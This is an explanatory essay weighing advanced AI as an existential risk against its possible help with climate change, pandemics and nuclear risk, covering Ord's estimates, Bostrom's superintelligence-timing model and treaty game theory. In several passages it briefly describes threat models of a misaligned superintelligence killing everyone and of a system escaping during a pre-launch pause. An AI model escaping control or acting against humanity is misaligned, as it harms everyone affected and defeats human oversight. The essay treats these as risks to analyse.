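# Advanced AI as the greatest existential risk and as a tool against climate change and other catastrophic risks

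## The two-sided claim and where it came from

People who study existential risk ask how humanity might go extinct, or survive but permanently lose most of its potential. The dangers they list usually include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Many of them consider advanced AI the greatest of these risks. Some of the same people think it could also reduce the others, by speeding up research on vaccines and clean energy or by helping rival governments reach and keep agreements.

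The two-sided claim is that advanced AI is the largest existential risk and that it could lower the other risks. Neither proposition implies the other.

Either proposition could be true without the other. AI could be the greatest danger and still do nothing for climate change if governments fail to cut emissions because of a collective action problem, in which each country gains by leaving the cuts to others, though all would be better off if all made them. More capable machines would not obviously change that. AI could also help with other risks without being the greatest one itself. A narrow AI system, built for one kind of task such as forecasting wind power, can save some emissions without endangering anybody. Someone who thinks an engineered virus is the most likely end of humanity may also think AI is the best hope of stopping it.

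An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, while a catastrophic risk is a risk of very great worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, illustrates the difference with two imagined nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people before civilisation recovers and one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if the generations that would have followed count too. A reader who gives those generations little weight has much less reason to rank AI so far above climate change.

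### Ord's estimates

Most of the numbers in this debate come from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimated the probability that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, he repeated the main figures and said which way each risk had moved since the book.

| Risk | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years | Direction by February 2024 |
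|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

"Unaligned" refers to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

Ord's numbers are best guesses based on the evidence on each danger, not outputs of a model, and he usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten. He asks readers not to treat them as objective or precise, because they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. The hundredfold gap between AI and climate change is therefore a serious claim, but the threefold gap between AI and pandemics is smaller than the usual rounding.

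Ord's reasons for his estimates also differ from row to row. He kept the nuclear figure low partly because there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction. Most of the climate figure came from extreme cases in which carbon emissions, or the warming they cause, are far greater than expected. He based the AI figure on a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom about goal-seeking systems that nobody had yet built.

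By 2024 Ord thought extreme climate change had become less likely. Emissions were heading between the lower two of the four standard pathways, well below the highest, RCP 8.5, on which many of the direst predictions depend. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk, however, had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and New START, the last arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace, had stopped funding it.

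Ord thought it was bad that the largest technology companies were now racing each other on AI, but good that governments had begun to take the danger seriously. Language models had displaced the game-playing agents of the 2010s. They were not inherently agents, and their training text was full of human moral judgement, but Ord expected people to turn them into powerful agents, as people have since done. He gave no new probabilities, reasoning that none had changed much relative to how coarsely they were rounded.

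Ord's estimates of existential risk from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change add up to about 3.5% over the century, against 10% for AI. An AI that eliminated all three risks would remove roughly a third as much risk as Ord attributes to AI itself. Nearly all of that reduction would come from pandemics, while climate change would account for a tenth of a percentage point. On Ord's numbers, AI's help with the climate would barely reduce existential risk, and its value would lie in averting a catastrophe that is not existential.

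AI both raises and lowers risk in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, increased the number of known structures from about 50 thousand to 200 million. Ord saw no direct effect on existential risk from this, but worried that faster progress in biology would create new dangers and leave less time to respond. Language models add to this worry by increasing the number of people who could learn to make a novel pathogen.

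### Why climate change usually ranks as catastrophic

Most of these authors expect climate change to do immense harm but doubt that it could cause human extinction. 80,000 Hours argues this using IPCC projections. The most likely outcome is 2–3°C of warming, with floods, famines and droughts that harm the poorest people most. The worst cases reach 6°C, and even then most of the Earth stays habitable. At 5°C, maize yields near the equator would fall by about 24%, while wheat yields in temperate regions would probably rise by about 18%. Crop yields in general have risen by around 200% since 1961, so if progress continues, a 30% loss would still leave them above today's level.

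The economic version of the argument is similar. If the world economy grows by 2.5% a year for 75 years, people end up about six times richer. If climate change then takes away 30%, which is about the gloomiest estimate of the damage, they are still 4.2 times richer. The arithmetic is sound, but critics attack the assumption that growth would continue undisturbed in a much hotter world.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists have hardly examined the worst cases of climate change. Text-mining of IPCC reports found that warming of 3°C or more gets less coverage than its likelihood warrants, and none of the IPCC's fourteen special reports is on catastrophic climate change. The paper describes several routes to disaster. Feedbacks could add warming that no emissions target controls. In one set of simulations, decks of low cloud break up at carbon dioxide levels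 the world could approach by the end of the century, adding about 8°C. Harvests could also fail in several regions at once. In the top four maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Such shocks could spread through food prices, finance and weak states and become a global crisis.

Kemp and colleagues point out that climate change could leave humanity unable to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war it would otherwise have survived. They call this latent risk. Lists like Ord's, which give one probability per danger, don't show climate change's part in such a collapse, because the collapse is counted under "nuclear war".

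They also object to the standard definition of existential risk, because nobody can say what would count as a loss of humanity's potential without first settling what humanity ought to value. They use population loss instead, defining global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Climate change might well rank higher by that measure, but the ranking would no longer be of threats to humanity's potential.

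Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied to Kemp and colleagues within months in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agree that the extremes should be studied but deny that scientists neglect them. The two highest-emission scenarios, which many researchers now consider implausible, account for about half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC volumes on impacts. Kemp and colleagues also relied on SSP3-7.0, a scenario that assumes a coal-heavy world with no climate policy in 2100. A more plausible high-end path gives 2.1–3.5°C of warming, with projected damages of about 2–15% of world output. Even under pessimistic growth assumptions, income per head more than doubles in most countries by 2100. Burgess and colleagues add that apocalyptic forecasts do harm, citing the overpopulation scares that contributed to China's one-child policy.

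In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues respond that counting mentions of scenarios does not measure how much extreme risk is studied. Each scenario describes human emissions that could lead to a range of temperatures, and leaves out how societies might break down. The usual cut-off at 2100 also excludes later warming.

Burgess and colleagues have the stronger argument on emissions, and Ord's update supports it. The best-known number in *Climate Endgame*, some 2 billion people living in extreme heat by about 2070, depends on the scenario they criticise. The reply from Kemp and colleagues holds up on cascades, because a projection of average economic damage is little help in judging whether a food crisis could set off a war. Even the physical evidence is less settled than either side's summary suggests. Ord takes from the IPCC a 95% chance that climate sensitivity is below 5°C,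 while Kemp and colleagues cite the same assessment for an 18% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is therefore uncertain and could easily be several times too low, though it would have to be a hundred times too low to match his figure for AI.

### From Yudkowsky to Bostrom

The two-sided claim is older than any of these estimates. Its best-known early statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people misjudge AI because the word "intelligence" makes them think of a gifted professor instead of what separates humans from other animals. Compared with the gap between humans and other animals, he argued, the gap between the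 village idiot and Einstein is tiny. He wrote that this mistake leads people to underestimate both the good and the bad effects AI could have.

The chapter then discusses the order in which dangerous technologies should arrive. Yudkowsky compared AI with nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules, by asking whether each would help with the other. An AI with reliably benevolent goals, which he called Friendly AI, should help people cope with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would supply huge computers, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to align. He therefore concluded that AI should come first. He extended this argument to other technologies. Success with Friendly AI should help with nearly any other problem, so he thought a catastrophic technology that makes AI neither easier nor harder should wait until after AI.

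That argument depends entirely on the word "success". Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump in machine intelligence was likely, in which case someone has to get the first such system right on the first attempt. He also admitted that there are no actuarial tables for AI risk, as there are for asteroid strikes, and no well-confirmed model for calculating it. He took this as a reason to worry more, but it is equally a reason not to be confident in any particular probability, including Ord's 1 in 10.

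Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had reached a similar conclusion about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Bostrom wrote that it could end disease, poverty and environmental destruction, and reduce or remove other existential risks. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive the risks from both technologies, but if superintelligence came first, humanity might face only the risks from superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible would minimize overall risk. The argument also depends on his premise that someone will probably build superintelligence sooner or later if it is feasible, because otherwise humanity could choose not to take the risk.

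Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that unsafe AI could cause human extinction and that well-designed AI could help avert long-term nuclear risks. They also point out that belief in the benefits makes it harder to act on the risk, because the promised benefits, along with the competitive advantage AI would give, would make any treaty to restrict it hard to enforce.

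### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. In a critical response, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), the AI developer Ben Goertzel read the book as a call for heavy regulation and perhaps for limiting AI development to a few government-approved researchers. The book also sharpened the old argument about order by distinguishing two ways a danger can relate to time. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, credits the distinction to Bostrom but notes some earlier mentions.

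A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Asteroids are the standard example: if nobody can deflect them, a large impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. With a constant yearly probability *h*, the chance of getting through *T* years unharmed is (1 − *h*)^*T*, which shrinks as *T* grows. A transition risk, or step risk, arises once, when the world passes into a new condition. The usual example is the arrival of superintelligence. The size of a transition risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. State risks therefore give a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. A transition risk by itself gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, because the better choice depends on whether people would use the extra time to make the transition safer.

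The forum's contributors are too quick to infer that most existential risk comes from transitions on the grounds that most of it is human-made. The risk of nuclear war is human-made too, but it accumulates year by year, much as the asteroid risk does. Climate change does not fit neatly as either a transition risk or one that accumulates in this way, because its danger grows with the stock of carbon already in the air.

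The distinction makes it possible to estimate roughly how much existential risk waiting adds. The background hazard is the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Spread evenly over the century, Ord's figures for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change give about 0.036% a year, or 1 in 2,800. A year's delay would therefore add at most that much existential risk from those three sources, even if superintelligence would remove them completely.

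Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the two writers who did most to shape the claim, have since drawn opposite conclusions from it. Yudkowsky now wants superintelligence held back. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Steven Adler summarizes their argument that a superintelligence would have reason to kill everyone, would be able to, and so would do it. Bostrom, in a 2026 paper, argues for building superintelligence to remove other dangers.

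Two further positions have less to do with superintelligence. Some people think AI's main promise is in coordination tools, which help parties find, verify or enforce agreements and may not require AI smarter than a person. Others deny that AI solves climate change, arguing that the obstacles are largely political and that the computers that run AI use a great deal of energy.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree about whether delaying advanced AI would lower total risk. How much AI can help against climate change depends on whether it cuts more emissions than it causes. The remaining question is whether AI helps rivals cooperate. This matters as much to those who want superintelligence held back as to advocates of coordination tools, because rival powers would have to agree on the restraint and keep to it.

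## The case for building superintelligence to remove other dangers

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most developed case for building superintelligence as a remedy for other dangers. Bostrom argues that the world is not safe without it. Around 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity already faces some existential risk, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. Some critics liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because declining to build superintelligence, unlike declining to play roulette, still leaves people in danger.

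He compares the choice to risky surgery instead. A patient with advanced heart disease can have a bypass operation and may die during it (a transition risk), or go without it and run a small risk of a fatal heart attack every day (a state risk). The patient might also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but would still run the daily risk in the meantime.

Bostrom writes that an aligned superintelligence could advise on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions, help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons or other emerging dangers. His examples do not include climate change, though the same reasoning would apply to it. This part of his case is the most relevant to other catastrophic risks, but it takes up only one short paragraph of a 45-page paper, nearly all the rest of which is about how long people live.

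### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes the average person alive today has about 40 years left without it. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, or roughly 1,400 more years of life on average. If the launch has probability *x* of killing everyone, expected remaining life after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years as long as *x* is below 97%.

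The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are a person's yearly chances of dying before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the weights for the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate *m*, people live another 1/*m* years on average, so life without superintelligence is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and the gamble is worth (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁. The formula gives the *x* at which the two are equal.

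Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect to live another 60 years instead of 40, the threshold falls to 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good, it rises to 67%.

When quality stays the same, the formula reduces to 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀, which is the proportion by which superintelligence cuts the death rate. The 97% threshold therefore restates the assumption that superintelligence would cut the death rate by 97%.

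### How much of this concerns war, pandemics and climate

The same formula gives the risk worth taking if superintelligence removed other existential risks but did nothing about ageing. Ord's estimates for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change give a combined hazard of about 0.036% a year, while the death rate in Bostrom's model is 2.5% a year. Removing all three dangers would cut that death rate by 1.4% and add about seven months to the average life. The highest acceptable risk of annihilation would then be 1.4%, well below the 10% that Ord attributes to AI. Climate change would account for 0.04 percentage points of that 1.4%.

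That calculation leaves out catastrophes that kill many people without ending humanity, which matter a lot to people alive today. Tripling the hazard to allow for them raises the threshold only to about 4%. To justify a 10% risk on these grounds alone, the dangers that superintelligence removes would have to kill about 20 million people a year on average. Bostrom does not argue this, but someone who expects engineered pandemics to become that deadly could.

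Bostrom explains that he adopts a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standard would also count possible future generations, making existential risk the central concern. He leaves that analysis for future work, but notes in a footnote that his paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile by the impersonal standard if they lower existential risk. Maximising humanity's chance of survival would therefore require a separate model, and the 97% figure, which concerns ageing, is not evidence about war or the climate.

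### How long to wait

In practice nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long a delay is worthwhile. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. He assumes that the launch would carry a risk *p*₀ today and that safety work cuts this risk by a fixed fraction *g* each year. Writing *r* for −ln(1 − *g*), the same rate in continuous form, the best time to launch is

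*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The table gives some results, with the speed of safety progress across the top.

| Risk if launched today | 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Now | Now | Now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Now | Now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
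| 50% | Now | 9 years | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| *Launch once risk falls to* | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the work is soon done, and very slow progress often favours one too because waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still useful. Bostrom emphasises that most of the delays are short. But in the bottom row, where safety progress is 5% a year, people should wait nine or 21 years, depending on the initial risk, and then launch a system that still has about a one in three chance of killing everyone.

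The delays also depend on a simplification that overstates the harm of waiting. A constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 more years of life, but it assumes the same risk of death every year, when most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.76% of the world's population a year. With that rate, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of nine for a 50% initial risk and 10% yearly progress. Nine years is too short, but 20 is too long because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

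When Bostrom discounts future years by 3%, the wait gets longer, because the extra centuries count for less while the danger of dying soon counts nearly as much as before. A better quality of life after launch shortens the wait. If the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens it too, since impatient people want the better life sooner. He also lets each additional year of life be worth slightly less than the one before, which makes people more cautious about risking the years they have. The general pattern of modest delays holds under each of these changes.

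The most important refinement separates the years before developers can build the system from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. During the pause, safety researchers can test the system itself and use its abilities in their work, whereas earlier they can study only its weaker precursors. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of very fast safety progress lasting weeks or months, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In this model, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years and comes after the system exists. Speeding up development can even be worthwhile if it brings the period of fast safety progress sooner.

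Bostrom's advice to build the system quickly and then pause before launch depends on safety work speeding up sharply once the system is finished. He gives sensible reasons to expect this, but he chose the rates himself, without data. His models also assume that AI can cause annihilation only at launch. Pausing would be much less attractive if a dangerous system could escape or be stolen during the pause.

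Bostrom does consider that the world may grow more dangerous around that time. AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread the means to make bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones or help set off a major war. On this account, earlier AI would have created some of the dangers that superintelligence would remove. Medical gains would arrive more slowly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach large numbers of people. He therefore expects any sudden change in death rates to be for the worse, which is a reason to keep the pause short.

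Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, it might drive development into secret programmes or require a totalitarian enforcement regime, and it would prolong the world's exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced. He finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is a few months, so such a pause could easily be shorter than the one his model favours.

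### Objections and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he was shocked to see Bostrom, a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, argue for haste. He objects to counting only people now alive. He also suspects Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which he boldly claims that the world should hurry and, when challenged, retreats to the modest claim that he has only worked out what a particular ethical view implies. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when the half of the analysis they postpone may come too late to matter.

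Häggström's objection about preferences does not depend on future generations. Bostrom's models measure how long and how well people live, but people want other things too. Häggström suggests that an ordinary person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, would not say 95%, 20%, or even 1%. He would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom does not mention consent.

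The 95% figure is a little unfair because, in the basic model, launching immediately at that level of risk makes sense only if safety work cuts the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. The point about consent is much harder to answer. In the surgery analogy, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but with superintelligence, a few companies or governments would decide for everyone, including people who would rather live out an ordinary life.

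Commenters on a forum where Bostrom posted the paper made similar complaints, and he answered some of them. One wrote that the calculation leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and in the paper he guesses that the two roughly cancel out. Accounting for the wish that the world not end would require the impersonal analysis he had put off. He added that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament", and that it is useful to work out what each component implies.

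Another commenter objected that the choice of ethical view settles the answer in advance. If only living people matter, and only AI can give them very long lives, the commenter argued, then of course they should gamble. Bostrom replied that governments usually decide on an even narrower basis, since they care relatively little about people now alive in other countries. The commenter cited climate regulation, which is planned decades ahead, as evidence that voters do care about people not yet born. Bostrom answered that governments still come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, and that they spend far less on preventing climate change than on amenities for the living.

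Bostrom is right about the spending, but the commenter has the better argument. Caring less about future people is different from not caring whether there are any, and even modest concern for them changes the results considerably. Another commenter tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, that sacrifice moves the launch from nine years away to about 22, which lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

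The commenter who ran this test also cited a footnote where Bostrom says that the probability of annihilation can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. If so, the go/no-go model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, yet the gamble looks worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because the plan leaves survivors. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technological progress continue. That distinction has some force, but launching a system that one expects may kill everybody is not clearly a case of letting something happen.

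The same commenter asked whether rerunning the model every year for the people then alive would always produce the same delay, so that the launch never comes. In the basic model it would not, because the risk at which launching becomes worthwhile stays fixed and safety work brings the actual risk closer to it each year.

Several readers thought Bostrom had neglected other ways to live longer. His paper does find that the best pause would be longer if death rates fell sharply before launch, but it doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline, though it has been slow so far, and he hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. This concession weakens his case for haste, because the more that weaker AI can do for people's health, the less they gain by taking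 the risk of building superintelligence.

### From "could solve" to "will be used to solve"

Many people reach Bostrom's optimistic conclusion by a shorter route that involves no life expectancies. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests said about AI in 463 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show. They recorded each argument as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and filled in premises that the speaker had left unstated but that the argument needed. Five speakers offered versions of an argument that superintelligence solves humanity's existential threats. It runs like this:

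1. Humanity faces existential threats from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, climate change and other sources.
2. Superintelligent or advanced AI is capable of identifying, neutralising or solving these threats.
3. AI can add to human intelligence and so help with problems beyond people's present abilities.
4. AI is therefore more likely to help humanity avoid destroying itself than to cause its destruction.

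By comparison, twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. The counts depend on whom Fridman invites, so they are not evidence of who is right.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. It compares the chance that AI saves humanity with the chance that AI destroys it, and none of the premises is about the second. They also show only that AI could solve the problems, so the argument needs a further premise that people will use AI to solve them or that AI will do it unasked. Such gaps are common, and Truong and colleagues found at least one unstated premise in 96% of the chains they extracted.

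The gap between finding a solution and using it varies by threat. It is smallest for pandemics, where people often lack knowledge that AI might supply, such as how to design a vaccine against a new virus. Most governments would want that vaccine and could use it without waiting for their rivals to agree. But the same knowledge could help an attacker, so the benefit depends on defenders making better use of it.

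The gap between knowing a solution and carrying it out is very wide for nuclear weapons. Governments already know how to dismantle warheads. They keep their arsenals because they fear one another, and a cleverer disarmament plan does not remove that fear. A superintelligence might help by finding new ways to verify an agreement, but a government that prefers to keep its weapons could still refuse to sign. The gap is narrower for climate change. Cheaper clean energy would spread partly by itself because buyers would choose it, but closing a coal plant early requires someone to accept a loss.

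Bostrom's list of benefits has the same difficulty. An AI that advises governments and helps them coordinate leaves the decisions to them, and they have so far failed to cooperate. Bostrom also hopes that AI could "steer or stabilize" dangerous dynamics, but to do that it may need enough power to act when governments object. Such an AI would not depend on their cooperation, but any failure of alignment would be far more dangerous, and whoever controlled the system would have a great deal of power over everyone else. Seven of the podcast speakers feared this, arguing that concentrated AI could make authoritarian control permanent.

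Elsewhere in his paper, Bostrom writes that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, but he does not apply the same condition to advice about war or bioweapons. In his models, everyone alive gains the full 1,400-year life expectancy as soon as the launch succeeds, although he expects medicines from slightly weaker systems to take years to reach people.

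Truong and colleagues found that when speakers disagreed about existential risk, their arguments rarely diverged first over values. Of 1,072 pairs of opposing arguments, 37% diverged first over cause and effect, 27% over forecasts, and only about 1% over a moral premise. By contrast, much of the dispute about Bostrom's paper concerns whether future people matter morally. The method may also miss such moral disagreements, because speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated and language models had to supply them.

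One speaker in the collection accepted that AI can solve valuable problems but said that doing so does not require superintelligence. On this view, narrow AI can do the work without the dangerous general abilities, and people can check and control it. If that is right, the surgery analogy leaves out the option of treating the patient with medicine instead. Bostrom's model gives that option little weight because it values a treatment mainly by the centuries of life it adds, and a narrow system for running power grids is not expected to add any.

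## The case for AI as a means of coordination

Advocates of coordination tools argue that climate change, arms races and the race to build advanced AI persist largely because governments fail to overcome collective action problems. If AI made agreements easier to find, check and enforce, it could lower several risks at once.

The argument works only if these problems are similar enough for the same tools to help with all of them. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives some reason to think they are. Whether governments want to limit an arms race, protect the environment or free up trade, they first have to bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then enforce it. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies the theory of environmental treaties to infectious disease, another problem that countries cannot solve by acting alone.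 But the problems differ in how many parties have to agree and how easily one of them can cheat undetected, and both differences affect how much AI can help.

### Ten blocs and a climate pact

Suppose the world consists of ten equal blocs, each of which can cut its emissions at a cost of 3. Each cut gives every bloc a benefit of 1, including the bloc that made it. A bloc that cuts alone pays 3 and gets back 1, a loss of 2. If all ten cut, each pays 3 and receives 10, a gain of 7. But whatever the others do, a bloc is 2 better off if it doesn't cut, so without an agreement no bloc cuts.

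Now suppose four blocs sign a pact that lapses if any member leaves. Each member receives 4 and pays 3, a gain of 1. A member that leaves ends the pact and gets nothing, so all four stay. The six outsiders receive 4 each and pay nothing. If one of them joined, there would be five cuts and it would gain 2, half of the 4 it gains by staying out. The pact is therefore stable at four members, and the world gains 28 in total, compared with 70 if all ten blocs made cuts.

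A pact of all ten with the same clause would not solve the problem, because nobody should believe the clause. If members did believe it, each would stay, since leaving would reduce its gain from 7 to nothing. But if one bloc left, the other nine could still gain 6 each by continuing to cut, so they would ignore the clause. The bloc that left would benefit from nine cuts without making its own, and would gain 9 instead of 7. With four members the threat is believable, because the three left behind would each give up 3 to receive 3 and have no reason to continue.

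The example is a simple case of the model in the economist Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). When *z* countries cut, a country that cuts gets −*c* + *dz*, and a country that does not cut gets *bz*. The number of countries that sign is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. Here *c* is 3 and both *b* and *d* are 1, so four countries sign. Barrett calls such treaties self-enforcing. He explained in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that no third party can enforce them, so they have to rely on the members' own interests.

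Barrett's gloomiest result is that treaties attract many members only when there is little to gain from them. The table applies his formula to the ten blocs at different costs, keeping the benefit of each cut at 1.

| Cost of a cut | Blocs that sign | Total gain if all ten cut | Total gain under the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 70 | 28 |
| 6 | 7 | 40 | 28 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

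In this example, AI that made clean energy cheaper could weaken a climate treaty instead of rescuing it. Halving the cost of a cut from 3 to 1.5 shrinks the pact from four blocs to two and lowers the total gain. Each bloc will make a cut for its own sake, without needing a treaty, only when the cut costs less than 1.

Worse climate damage has a similar effect. If each cut were worth 2 to every bloc instead of 1, only two blocs would sign. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) reaches a comparable result in a more realistic model with tipping points, thresholds beyond which the climate shifts abruptly. In that model, the threat of tipping strengthens free-riding and shrinks the stable coalition.

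Real countries are not equal, and economists have spent three decades making the model more complex. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Without extra incentives, typically only two or three countries join. Larger coalitions can form when countries differ, but mainly by including members whose cuts do little for anyone. Economists have tried to enlarge the agreement through measures such as payments between members, punishments and links to other issues. In their own model, Grabisch and colleagues find that charging countries for leaving can also produce a larger stable coalition. An exit fee above 2 would keep all ten blocs in a full pact, but it would also give a wary bloc another reason not to sign.

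The Paris Agreement is a weak counterexample to this argument. Nearly every country has joined because it requires little of them. Each country chooses its own target, and the agreement has little means of enforcing it. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a better counterexample. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) credits much of its success to a ban on trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. The members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Rich countries also helped poorer ones pay the cost of complying, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. Because many of the chemicals are also greenhouse gases, the Montreal Protocol had by then reduced emissions about four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty of the time, was meant to.

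In the ten-bloc example, a trade penalty of slightly more than 2 on every outsider would lead all ten blocs to join. *Earth stewardship* describes a gentler version, suggested by the economist William Nordhaus, in which members of a climate agreement give one another trade benefits that outsiders do not get. Barrett doubts that broad trade penalties would work as well for the climate as they did for ozone. A penalty severe enough to change a large country's energy policy would also hurt the countries that impose it and could start a trade war.

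### What better verification changes

A member of the pact that secretly fails to cut saves 3 but loses the benefit of 1 from its own cut, so it gains 2 by cheating. If the others detect cheating with probability *p*, a fine *F* deters it only if *pF* is at least 2. The fine therefore has to be at least 10 if the chance of detection is 20%, but only 2.5 if the chance is 80%. A fine of 10 is more than the 7 that a bloc gains even when everyone cuts, so a government that was caught would probably abandon the treaty rather than pay it, though it might well pay 2.5.

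This is the best part of the case for AI verification, but it doesn't address the six outsiders, who haven't broken any agreement. Barrett tested the point by assuming that every country keeps the agreements it signs, which is the most verification could achieve. The number of signatories was still the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. He concluded that the real constraint on cooperation is deterring free riders, and that compliance is comparatively easy once a treaty has done that.

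The record of the Kyoto Protocol supports him. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 30% above that target. The other members could already see this in the published figures, so better monitoring would not have given them any new information.

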